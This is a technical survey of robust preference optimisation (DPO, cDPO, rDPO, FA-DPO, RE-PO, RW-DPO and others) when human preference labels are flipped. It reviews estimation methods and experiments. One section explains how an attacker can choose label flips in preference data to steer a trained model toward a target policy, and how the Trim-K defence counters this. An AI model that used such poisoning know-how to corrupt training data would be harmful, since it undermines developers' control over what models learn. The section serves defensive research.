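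Sampling error in the estimated flip rate also matters. Qu and colleagues built re-checked sets of 256 pairs for a summarisation task and 512 for a dialogue task. They had three language models check each label and reversed it if all three marked it wrong. They used these sets to train a rival weighting method, not to estimate a flip rate. If a perfect check of 256 pairs found 20% flipped, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 25%. With a true rate of 20%, a preference of 0.9 should have a margin of 2.2. Assuming a rate of 15% would give a margin of 1.7, and assuming 25% would give 3.9.

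Requiring all three models to agree probably makes the count of errors too low, since one model's mistake is enough to leave a wrong label in place. Qu and colleagues also warn that a small set with correct labels may still be unrepresentative. They drew their summarisation sample in proportion to the subjects of the posts, which helps but doesn't ensure a typical mix of easy and hard comparisons.

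Repeated labels offer another way to estimate errors, without a clean set. Suppose that every pair has one correct answer and that three annotators make independent errors at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The first two agree on 86% of pairs, the first and third on 77%, and the last two on 74%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Each correlation is the product of the two annotators' values of 1 − 2ε, so the first annotator's value is

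√(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9,

which means an error rate of 5%. The others follow in the same way. Taking the positive root assumes that the annotators are right more often than wrong.

Close calls distort this calculation too. If every pair has p = 0.9 and each annotator draws a separate choice before any flip, all three correlations shrink by a factor of 0.64, and the first annotator's estimated error rate rises from 5% to 14%. The annotators are still ranked correctly, but their estimated error rates are too high. Crowd-BT, the annotator model described earlier, can separate close calls from annotator errors because it assumes the Bradley-Terry curve, but that assumption may be wrong. Repeated labels also multiply the cost of annotation, though repeating them on a subset of pairs may be enough if every annotator labels part of it. Annotators who share a misconception will agree on wrong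 answers, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

### Choosing a rate with validation data

Instead of estimating the rate, one can train a model at each of several assumed rates and keep the best, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues do in their dialogue experiment. They compare models by accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. If the held-out labels also contain flips, this comparison may still work. A model matches a recorded label if it matches the clean label and no flip follows, or if it contradicts the clean label and a flip does follow. With a clean accuracy of a, this gives

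noisy accuracy = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

The right-hand side increases with a whenever ε is below one half, so uniform flips shrink the differences between models but, on average, don't change their order. With 40% flips, models with clean accuracies of 80% and 70% score 56% and 54%.

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. Suppose only the better model is right on 15% of pairs and only the worse model is right on 5%. With clean labels, about 76 pairs are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. With 40% flips, it takes about 2,000. The flips in the validation set must also be independent of those in the training set. If the same flipped pair appears in both, a model that has memorised the wrong label gains validation accuracy.

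Even with unlimited labels, accuracy can't identify the true flip rate, because every assumed rate below one half gives margins with the correct signs and therefore the same accuracy. Differences in accuracy come from finite data, optimisation and memorisation. These differences are good reasons to prefer one setting, but the most accurate model's assumed rate isn't an estimate of the true rate, and might change with longer training or more data.

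Validation losses depend on the size of the margins, but on noisy labels they don't identify the right rate either:

| Measure on noisy validation labels | What it favors |
|---|---|
| DPO loss | Margins that match q, so an assumed rate of zero |
| Exact noisy likelihood, each model with its own rate | No particular rate, as long as each model can fit q |
| rDPO loss, each model with its own rate | High rates |

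Comparing rDPO losses computed at different values of e is an easy mistake to make. For any fixed model with a positive average margin on the recorded labels, raising e lowers the rDPO loss, because the loss subtracts a larger multiple of the margin. Scoring every model with the rDPO loss at a single rate gives a fair comparison only if that rate is the true one.

The solution is to validate on clean labels, even if there are only a few hundred. The ordinary DPO loss on these labels is lowest when σ(z) equals the clean preference, so comparing the loss across assumed rates picks out the right one. The labels can be fresh opinions, unlike when counting disagreements, because a second annotator's honest choice on a close pair is a valid draw from p. The new annotators must have the same preferences as the original ones and make few slips. The clean-data method that Qu and colleagues use for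 comparison also minimises the DPO loss on a re-checked set, but it learns a weight for each pair instead of one rate.

Developers can also use a reward model or human judges to compare the responses that the models generate. This measures what developers ultimately care about, but the best rate depends on the judge. Either way, each candidate rate requires its own training run.

### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* tries to make the rate unnecessary. Its idea comes from peer prediction, a way of rewarding people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. Agreement with another person's report earns a reward, but only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement one would expect by chance. The peer loss treats noisy labels as the other person's reports. For each example n it draws two more at random, j and k, and computes

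loss(prediction for n, label of n) − loss(prediction for j, label of k).

The second term of peer loss pairs a prediction with an unrelated label, so a model gains nothing by favoring whichever label is more common. Let e₊ and e₋ be the flip rates of the two classes. The paper proves that the expected peer loss on noisy labels equals (1 − e₊ − e₋) times the expected peer loss on clean labels. When this factor is positive, the minimum stays the same, so one can train a model without knowing either rate.

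The proof assumes that flips depend on nothing about the example except its class, and that the two flip rates add up to less than 1. The guarantee for accuracy also requires both classes to be equally common. If they are not, the excess error can be as large as the difference between their frequencies. Multiplying the second term by a suitable weight removes this error, but calculating the weight requires the flip rates. In their experiments, Liu and Guo tuned the weight on noisy validation data.

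In those experiments, peer loss often did better than backward correction, the classification version of rDPO, even though backward correction had the true rates. These are accuracies for small neural networks on six balanced datasets with 40% of labels flipped in both classes:

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Backward correction | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 88.3% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Splice | 62.6% | 75.4% | 81.9% |
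| Diabetes | 55.1% | 64.5% | 71.9% |
| German | 55.6% | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| Waveform | 83.5% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Image | 73.2% | 72.0% | 74.1% |

Backward correction performed better on Waveform and Image when the classes had flip rates of 20% and 40%, but knowing the exact rate doesn't guarantee the best classifier.

Peer loss was designed for classes whose labels flip at different rates. Uniform preference flips are simpler because they don't change which model makes the fewest errors, and the peer loss paper notes that the second term of the loss can have zero weight when both classes flip at the same rate. That term therefore has little to correct if the goal is accuracy.

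If the goal is to recover margins, peer loss doesn't help either. Suppose that a dataset presents the two responses in random order, so the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better". A label from an unrelated pair is then a coin toss, and the average second term is ½[l(z) + l(−z)]. Subtracting this from the DPO loss leaves

l(z) − ½[l(z) + l(−z)] = ½[l(z) − l(−z)] = −z/2.

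This is the linear loss described earlier, which is not designed to match the strength of a preference. With many labels, the margin grows without limit towards the majority's choice unless one stops training early or penalises large margins. The stopping point or penalty then determines how strong the learned preferences are.

Peer loss and loss correction also depend on having many similar examples. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, compares them with a network that memorises, predicting each label as often as it appears for that example. He proves that both methods are very likely to do better than memorisation on frequent examples, but have a real chance of doing worse on rare ones.

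Even a correct flip rate offers little protection to unusual prompts, because they have few similar pairs in the data. With a flip rate of 40%, a group of three near-identical pairs with the same correct answer has at least two wrong labels 35% of the time. If exactly two are wrong, a network that memorises the labels gives the wrong answer two thirds of the time, while rDPO with the correct rate pushes the model towards certainty in the wrong answer. With 101 similar pairs, a wrong majority occurs only about 2% of the time. Even with three pairs, the confident prediction is still better on average, since it is wrong 35% of the time, compared with 40% for memorising.

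### Flips added for privacy

There is one practical situation in which the user knows the rate exactly. In randomized response, the annotator's software flips each answer at random before anyone else sees it, so that no recorded label proves what the annotator thought. The designer chooses a privacy budget b, and the software flips the label with probability

ε = 1 / (1 + exp(b)).

A recorded label is then genuine with probability exp(b)/(1 + exp(b)). The ratio of these probabilities is exp(b), which is the most by which one label can change an observer's odds about the annotator's real preference. A smaller budget gives more privacy and noisier data:

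| Privacy budget | Flip rate | Largest change in the odds | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 7.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 5% | 20 times | 1.2 times |

The last column uses 1/(1 − 2ε)², the minimum factor by which flipping increases the number of labels needed. For a preference of 0.9 and a privacy budget of 1, estimating the margin equally well takes about 11 times as many labels as it would without flipping.

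*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* studies reward models in this setting. Theory matches practice unusually well here because the software flips each label independently and with the same probability.

The designed rate covers only the designed flips, however. Suppose annotators already make mistakes at a rate of 10% and the software adds flips with a budget of 1. Two flips cancel, so the combined rate is

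0.10 + 0.27 − 2 × 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.32.

A user who enters 0.27 corrects for the privacy noise but not for the human mistakes, so a preference of 0.9 settles at 0.82, as it would under plain DPO without privacy protection. The value 0.27 underestimates the total flip rate, which is safer than overestimating it.

The privacy protection covers only the label, not the prompt or the responses, and it weakens if the same annotator answers repeatedly. For example, two separately randomized answers to the same question, each with a privacy budget of 1, can change an observer's odds by a factor of 7.4.

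Correcting for privacy flips amplifies any tampering that happens after the software adds the flips. Suppose an attacker changes 5% of the labels on a pair, all in favor of one response. If the attack comes before the flips, they dilute the change and the correction restores it, so the estimated preference moves by 5 percentage points. If the attack comes after the flips, the correction divides the full 5 points by 1 − 2ε, so with a privacy budget of 1 the estimate moves by 11 points. Zhou, Wu and Orabona analyse private and corrupted labels together, which is sensible because a known flip rate doesn't account for labels that someone changed on purpose.

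## Uneven flips and methods that judge each pair

Privacy software flips every label with the same probability, but annotators may make more mistakes on close comparisons or unfamiliar subjects, and some are more careless than others. When the probability of a flip varies between pairs, a correction that uses the average rate can be wrong for every pair.

### Where the average rate goes wrong

Suppose that no labels flip in one half of the data and 40% flip in the other half. The average is 20%, so the user gives rDPO an assumed rate of 0.2. The correction divides each preference probability's distance from one half by 0.6, whatever the flips did to it. The distance ends up at 1.67 times its clean value in the first half and 0.33 times in the second. With unlimited labels and complete freedom to set each margin, the results are:

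| Clean preference p | Correct margin | rDPO, no flips | rDPO, 40% flips | Plain DPO, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | no finite optimum | 0.55 | 0.32 |

rDPO over-corrects the pairs without flips, and their margins grow without limit once p reaches 0.8. Plain DPO would have got these pairs exactly right. On the noisy pairs, rDPO under-corrects and recovers only a small part of the lost margin. Nor does it make the two halves more alike. At p = 0.7, the margin in the clean half is 5.3 times the margin in the noisy half under plain DPO, and 6 times under rDPO.

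This is only a problem if the model can tell the two halves apart. Let z be the margin for the clean label. Averaged over the flips, the rDPO loss on a pair with flip rate ε is

l(z) + z(ε − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the example, the second term rewards each unit of margin on clean pairs by a third of a unit and penalizes it by the same amount on noisy ones. If the noisy half comes from a careless annotator who received pairs at random, the model can't treat the halves differently, so the reward and penalty cancel and the average rate is correct. They don't cancel if the flips fall on a kind of pair the model can recognise.

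Even with random assignment, ignoring who labelled each pair wastes data. When a preference is close, a label with flip rate ε carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean label. This fraction is 1 for the careful annotator and 0.04 for the careless one, so the average is 0.52. Treating all labels as 20% noisy lowers it to 0.36, so knowing who labelled each pair helps as much as having about 44% more labels.

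A change in β may be enough to correct for flips that cluster on pairs with similar rewards. Suppose the flip rate falls smoothly from 25% for equal rewards to 20% at a reward difference of 2 and 10% at a difference of 4. One such curve makes the observed preference probability exactly σ((r₁ − r₂)/2), the same as for unflipped labels from annotators whose rewards are half as large. Plain DPO fits these data perfectly, and halving β restores the intended log-ratios. Running rDPO with a rate of 0.15 on the same data would remove the finite optimum for every pair with a reward difference of 4 or more.

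On some prompts, most labels may be wrong. If a shared misconception flips 60% of the labels on a subject, a clean preference of 0.9 appears as 0.42 in the data. rDPO with its flip rate set to 0.2 moves it to 0.37, even further from the clean value.

The chance of a flip can also depend on which response is better, and Qu and colleagues allow for this with two rates per pair, one for each possible correct answer. For example, annotators may be drawn to long responses. If the shorter response would win 60% of clean labels, but 40% of the labels in its favor flip and none in favor of the longer response do, the shorter response wins only 36% of recorded labels. The flips reverse the majority even though both rates are below one half, which cannot happen when the two rates are equal.

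### Learning rates from features and annotators

A direct remedy is to keep the exact noisy likelihood and give each pair its own flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this with FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO) in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They predict the rate by logistic regression on six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards (β times the log-ratio to the reference model). After warming up the flip model, they alternate between updating it and the language model.

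FA-DPO has the same gradient weight as the exact likelihood, but with the pair's own flip rate in place of ε. The weight is zero when that rate is one half and negative when it is higher, so FA-DPO can learn to reverse labels on a kind of pair that annotators usually get wrong. At a margin of zero and an estimated rate of 0.8, the weight is −0.3, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO.

FA-DPO has two theoretical guarantees. If the flip rates are accurate, the loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean labels. If the language model's preference probabilities are accurate, the flip model's parameters converge quickly to the right values. Each theorem assumes that one of the two models is already accurate, so neither shows that learning both together works. The second theorem also treats the flip model's update as a convex problem. But for a fixed language model the loss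 is bounded, like the exact likelihood, so it cannot be convex everywhere, and the theorem is best read as a local result.

The choice of features limits which flips FA-DPO can correct. All six features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the estimated rate cannot depend on which response is better. The model can represent annotators who err more often when lengths differ, but not annotators who favor the longer response. Another feature is the size of the reward gap, and flips that depend on this gap can look the same as softer preferences, as in the example with halved rewards. In that case, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone how much of the disagreement comes from flips.

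Xu and colleagues tested the method on flips that are unusually easy to learn. They scored each pair with a randomly initialised logistic model of its features and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8, so the flips followed a fixed rule. The learned flip model used only the length features, but its estimates still had a 0.94 correlation with the simulated rates. With 20% of labels flipped in a dialogue dataset, the warm-up raised accuracy on clean test pairs from 77–85% to 97–99%.

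Annotator identities are more direct evidence than features of the text. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability, as Crowd-BT does, and learn it during training with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Each round has three steps:

1. For each label, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability w that it is genuine, given the model's current margin and the annotator's current reliability.
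2. Update the language model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse.
3. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

For the DPO loss, the second step gives the gradient of the exact noisy likelihood, so RE-PO adds only the third step. On MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 identified annotators, Cao and colleagues found a reliable majority and a tail of annotators whose labels received less weight. Some annotators in that tail could have unusual tastes, because the method assumes one set of true preferences and treats any departure from it as error.

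Most public datasets don't record who labelled each pair. For these datasets, Cao and colleagues treat all labels as coming from one virtual annotator, as in their main experiments on data built from UltraFeedback prompts. RE-PO with the DPO loss then maximises the exact likelihood with one learned flip rate, so it is also a global correction. As with any trainable rate, if the model memorises its labels, the estimated rate falls to zero and training becomes plain DPO.

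The theory behind *RE-PO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, shows that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. But it assumes that the model's preference probabilities already match the clean ones. In practice, the starting point mattered. All margins are zero when training begins, so w equals the starting reliability for every label and the update leaves it unchanged until the model has learned something. A starting value of 0.9 gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, and values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave about 31%. (The unadjusted win rates differed by less than two points.)

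### Weights that depend on the model's own judgement

Other methods need neither features of the noise nor annotator identities, and infer a label's reliability from how well the model agrees with it. Qu and colleagues train a small network to assign each pair a weight between 0 and 1, using the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards. Their theorem guarantees the ideal weights described earlier only if a second dataset with clean labels guides the learning. Their practical method replaces the clean labels with a consistency test:

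1. Make a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. Translate some prompts into Chinese and back, leaving the responses alone.
3. Where the trial model gives one response at least a 60% chance of winning on the original prompt, measure how well this preference survives the rewording.
4. Adjust the weighting network to improve consistency, then make the real update.

However, a model that has firmly learned a flipped preference can be consistently wrong under any rewording, and the theorem no longer applies once consistency replaces clean labels. On a summarisation task with 20% flips, the learned weights separated genuine labels from flipped ones, with averages of 0.72 and 0.33. With 40% flips in dialogue data, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two kinds of label.

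RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, gives every pair a free weight of its own. The model's probability for the recorded label becomes

wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z).

As in Crowd-BT, a weight of 1/2 makes the label uninformative and a weight of 0 reverses it. Without further constraints, the weights would be useless, because the best weight would be 1 for every positive margin and 0 for every negative one, and the labels would then agree with the model whatever it had learned.

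A penalty prevents this by charging for any weight below 1. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps most weights at exactly 1. It then flattens, and once a weight falls below the saturation weight, exp(−aλ), further distrust adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty for a full reversal is therefore finite, at aλ²/2. If the slope were constant, that penalty would be infinite, because u is infinite at w = 0.

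Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit with all weights at 1, then alternates between updating the weights and running weighted DPO. For the weight update, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread. Margins grow during training, and a fixed cut-off on the raw values would flag more and more pairs. Let m = 2σ(z) − 1 for the rescaled margin, and let s be the penalty's slope at the current weight, λ + log(w)/a, or zero if that is negative. The weight stays at 1 if m is positive. Otherwise its new value is

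s(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + s)),

capped at 1. In the first round this lowers the weight only if the rescaled margin is below −c, where λ = exp(c) − 1. The user sets this cut c and the saturation weight. As a weight falls, the slope falls too, which can lower the weight further in the next round.

To recover flips, Luo and colleagues use a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3. With these settings, if a pair's rescaled margin stays fixed at −3, its weight falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and then exactly 0. From that point the pair trains the model towards the reversed label. Their language-model experiment used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. With those settings, the same pair's weight settles at 0.57, and no weight falls below one half. So on a language model, RW-DPO nearly discards suspicious labels but never reverses them.

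Unlike those of the other methods, the guarantees cover which labels flipped as well as what the model learns. They apply to a linear model with a fixed number of features, in which every label is either reliable or reversed. If the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction and preferences become increasingly clear-cut as the data grow, a fixed number of rounds keeps the direction right and finds nearly all flips, even if a constant share of labels is flipped. The proof doesn't show that more rounds improve the direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that every configuration they report violates a condition of the main theorems, and that an extended version covers the flip-recovery settings but not the language model settings.

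The requirement on the initial fit is the one most likely to fail when flips are uneven. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction of a DPO fit as well as shrink it, even when they affect a minority of pairs. If the recorded labels consistently follow some other preference, plain DPO learns that preference, and RW-DPO stays close to its initial fit.

### Discarding, hedging and mixing

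*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, but fixes the sum of the weights in advance. The best solution then gives a weight of 0 to the pairs with the highest loss and 1 to the rest, so ROPO alternates between training and dropping a set share of the data, 20% by default. It never reverses a label. To tolerate the remaining flips, it adds a multiple of σ(−z) to the DPO loss. This term is bounded, but its minimum puts every preference probability at 0 or 1, so it favors the right order of responses over the right strength of preference. In an experiment on summaries, 60% of the pairs that ROPO would drop had flipped labels and the other 40% were correct. The paper guarantees only that the procedure converges. Liang and colleagues assume uniform flips and argue that rates depending on the correct answer add nothing new, since swapping the two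 responses swaps the answer. This argument holds for the order in which responses appear, but not for a bias towards long responses.

Dropping high-loss pairs also removes honest disagreement. If 80% of annotators truly prefer one response and no labels flip, dropping the 20% of labels that contradict the majority makes the remaining labels unanimous.

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies distributionally robust optimisation. It hedges against a range of possible errors in the data without estimating which labels are wrong, and a robustness parameter controls how much it hedges. Luo and colleagues class it as a global method and note that its guarantee bounds the worst-case risk but does not cover individual flips.

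PLC-DPO judges each pair individually, using a fixed formula based on the standardised margin to calculate the probabilities that the pair is clean, flipped or tied. It then mixes three corresponding losses in those proportions, so it always gives some weight to the reversed label. When Luo and colleagues examined a trained language model, this weight averaged about 11% and fell on flipped and clean pairs alike. PLC-DPO still matched RW-DPO in their comparison, which suggests its benefit there didn't come from finding the flips.

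### How well anyone can spot a flip

There is a limit on how well any method can detect a flip from one label. Suppose someone knows the true margin d of a pair and sees a single label. The label contradicts the likely preference either because the annotator made the less likely choice or because the label flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if a flip is as likely as not, even the best rule misjudges the pair with probability

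1 / (1 + exp(|d|)),

which is 12% at a margin of 2. Real flip rates are lower, and this changes the result slightly. The smallest possible error is then either the value above or the flip rate itself, whichever is smaller, since one can always declare every label genuine. With 10% flips and a margin of 2, declaring every label genuine is in fact the best rule.

The chance that a contradicting label really is a flip shows the difficulty more clearly:

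| True margin | Smallest error if flips are as likely as not | Contradicting label is a flip, 10% flip rate | Contradicting label is a flip, 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 69% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 98% | 99% |

Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, or a 99.995% preference for one response, which few comparisons between two fluent responses could reach. These figures also assume the margins are known, but a real method has to learn them from the same noisy labels.

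The results for RW-DPO fit this limit. In simulations where flips occurred only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean pairs. On a language model with uniform flips, it flagged about 30% of the flips and 11–13% of the clean pairs. At a 20% flip rate, that means roughly six in ten of the labels it flagged had not been flipped.

So a global correction is still useful for close pairs. We can't tell which of their labels flipped, but a known flip rate is enough to correct the average. This matters most for estimating how strong preferences are. Luo and colleagues point out that this strength can be learned only from close pairs, because clear-cut pairs show only the direction of the preferences.

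If flips are uniform, the exact likelihood already weights each pair as well as possible given one label, the margin and the flip rate. A more elaborate weighting can improve on this only by using further evidence, such as annotator identities or repeated labels, or by reducing the damage from memorisation and badly estimated margins.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

Knowing the average flip rate gives rDPO little protection when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Suppose that prompts about one subject make up 5% of a dataset and an attacker flips 80% of their labels. The overall flip rate is 4%, and a user who knows this gives rDPO that rate. A clean preference of 0.9 on the subject appears as 0.26 in the labels, and rDPO moves it to 0.24. Methods that use the model's predictions to judge each pair can also fail. Once the model has learned the reversed preference, the few unflipped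 labels on the subject contradict its predictions, so these methods would discount or even reverse them.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai use the fact that flipping a label in DPO with a log-linear policy changes the pair's gradient by βv throughout training, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. This is because the genuine label pushes the model towards its winner with weight σ(−z), the flipped label pushes the other way with weight σ(z), and these weights always add up to 1. An attacker can therefore work out every shift in advance and choose flips whose shifts all point towards a target policy.

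The global corrections rescale this shift, cDPO by a factor of 1 − 2e and rDPO by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). At an assumed rate of 0.2, these factors are 0.6 and 1.67. Plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have the same curvature at a given margin, so to a first approximation the same attack moves the minimum 1.67 times as far under rDPO as under plain DPO.

A defender can calculate the sizes of the shifts too, because reversing a pair changes only the sign of v. The Trim-K defence assumes that the attacker flips at most K labels. It ranks all pairs by β times the length of v, removes the K highest and trains on the rest. The removed pairs are those on which a flip could do the most harm, and Trim-K does not try to find which labels were flipped. A softer version gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

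With N pairs, let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that, whichever labels the attacker flips, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the clean gradient on all the data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first part comes from removing good data, and the second from flips among the remaining pairs. But the constant shift also gives plain DPO a bound of S/N, which is always smaller than the bound with trimming. For example, if N is 10,000, K is 500, the cutoff score is β and the removed pairs have an average score of 1.5β, the bound is 0.178β with trimming and 0.075β without it.

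Trimming can still help, because the first part of the bound is a pessimistic estimate. If the removed pairs have about the same average clean gradient as the rest, removing them barely changes that average, and the bound falls to 0.053β. The paper gives a sharper version of the theorem that uses the actual change instead of the estimate. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on how similar the most influential pairs' average clean gradient is to that of the others, which is hard to check when their labels may be false. The ranking is also less reliable for a neural network, because the features change during training.

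### What the user still has to know

None of these methods asks for the flip rate, but each has settings or assumptions that take its place:

| Method | What the user supplies | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Features and a warm-up schedule | The features explain the flips |
| RE-PO | Starting reliability and update speed | The model's preference probabilities are roughly right |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | Confidence cut-off and a way to reword prompts | Stable judgements tend to be correct |
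| RW-DPO | Cut and saturation weight | Plain DPO starts in the right direction |
| ROPO | Share of pairs to drop and strength of the added term | Flipped labels have the highest losses |
| Dr. DPO | Robustness parameter | The errors fall within the range it hedges against |
| PLC-DPO | A preset formula for the three states | The formula fits the data |
| Trim-K | Largest possible number of flips | Influential pairs are dispensable |

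Some of these settings amount to assuming a flip rate. RE-PO's starting reliability of 0.9 is equivalent to a rate of 10%. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20% of pairs and explain why this works by citing estimates that 20–30% of preference labels are wrong. They also acknowledge that a share fixed in advance may remove too much or too little. A cut-off on raw margins also implies a rate, because the best rule flags a contradicting label when |d| exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). Trim-K needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and a limit set too high removes many good pairs even if there is no attack.

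A substitute setting is still an improvement if one value works at many flip rates. The best evidence of this is for RW-DPO. Luo and colleagues chose its cut-off in a single run with 20% flips and kept it for flip rates from zero to 30%, and performance did not fall as the rate rose. The method of Qu and colleagues is more sensitive to its cut-off. On summaries with 20% flips, it beat plain DPO in 55%, 62% and 51% of comparisons at cut-offs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70.

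The assumptions in the last column are harder to remove by tuning. Most of them require a model that is already right about most pairs, and Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust the wrong labels. Developers who collect their own data can reduce this dependence on the model by recording who labelled each pair and having several people label some of the pairs. Both practices provide evidence about errors that doesn't come from the model.

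## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Experimenters who flip labels themselves know the flip rate and can compare each result with training on the original labels. These experiments are the fairest test of cDPO and rDPO because the noise takes exactly the form that the losses assume.

### The film-review test of 2024

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews, in the experiment described earlier. GPT-2 large completed reviews from their first 20 tokens, and 40% of the training labels were wrong. They compared rDPO with plain DPO, cDPO, IPO and SLiC.

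The order of the results has a simple explanation. The experimenters kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and always labelled the higher-scoring review as better, so before the flips every preference was certain (p = 1). After the flips, 60% of labels favor the better review. The last column below shows the margin at which each loss would settle with unlimited labels, if both corrections use a rate of 0.4:

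| Training loss | Mean reward, 200 steps | Mean reward, 1,000 steps | Calculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | no finite optimum |
| DPO on unflipped labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | no finite optimum |

The rewards follow the calculated margins almost perfectly. SLiC has no correction for flips, but it beat DPO slightly, as one would expect if reward depended mainly on margin size. rDPO pushes margins up without limit, which is a danger on ordinary data but correct here, because DPO on clean labels does the same.

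The task was also very easy. After 200 steps, or 3,200 pairs, rDPO already matched training on clean labels. At a 40% flip rate, 3,200 noisy labels carry at most about as much information as 128 clean ones.

The reported standard deviations describe the spread between reviews, not between training runs. DPO's mean of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.32 match a split in which 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest 0, so its model still wrote a negative review about one time in eight. It is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. DPO's mean reward fell from 0.93 to 0.72 between steps 200 and 400 and then recovered to 0.88, a much larger change than the final gap between DPO and cDPO.

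Ray Chowdhury and colleagues don't say which flip rate they used in the losses, so it could be the true 0.4 or a value tuned by cross-validation. They also report rewards without reporting how far each model moved from its reference. This favors whichever loss moves the model furthest, since a model can get more reward by moving further.

The test was repeated with a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). The uncorrected reward loss led to a mean reward of 0.78, the smoothed loss to 0.87 and the unbiased loss to 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt results with direct preference optimization. Shrunken margins cannot explain the improvement, because smoothing shrinks the reward differences further. Smoothing may have helped by keeping the reward model from memorising flipped labels,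 but the experiment didn't test this.

### Later comparisons

Three papers from 2026 include cDPO and rDPO as baselines for newer methods. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs labeled by which response is safer. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. GPT-4.1 mini then judged how often each model's response was safer than the one the dataset marks as better. Their method, CompassDPO, limits the influence of pairs with high losses. For cDPO and rDPO, they used the settings recommended in the original papers but did not list the rates.

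Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to answer users in Anthropic's dialogue data, with 20–40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared the responses on 800 prompts with those of plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Many of these comparisons were ties. With 20% flips on TL;DR, rDPO clearly beat plain DPO with a reported win rate of only 45%, because it lost 13% of comparisons and tied the other 42%. The table below counts each tie as half a win.

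The fine-tuning test by Luo and colleagues is the most useful of the three because they gave both corrections the true rate of injected flips and repeated every run with three random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They then used a reward model to compare each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a score of 50 means that the method fully made up for the flips.

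Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with a linear model, whose true parameters are known. They measured relative error, the distance between the estimated and true parameters divided by the length of the true parameter vector. In one design the flips were random, and in the other they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

The table lists all these results. Where a row covers several flip rates, the scores appear in the same order as the rates:

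| Test and measure | Flip rate (%) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Paper's own method | Rate given to cDPO and rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, mean reward | 40 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | rDPO | Not stated |
| IMDb with PPO, mean reward | 40 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | Unbiased reward loss | Not stated |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, win rate against the dataset's better response | 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 | 44.2 / 45.1 / 43.2 / 41.8 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 43.9 / 42.7 | 46.5 / 46.3 / 44.1 / 43.0 | 59.9 / 58.2 / 56.5 / 55.1 | Original papers' recommendations |
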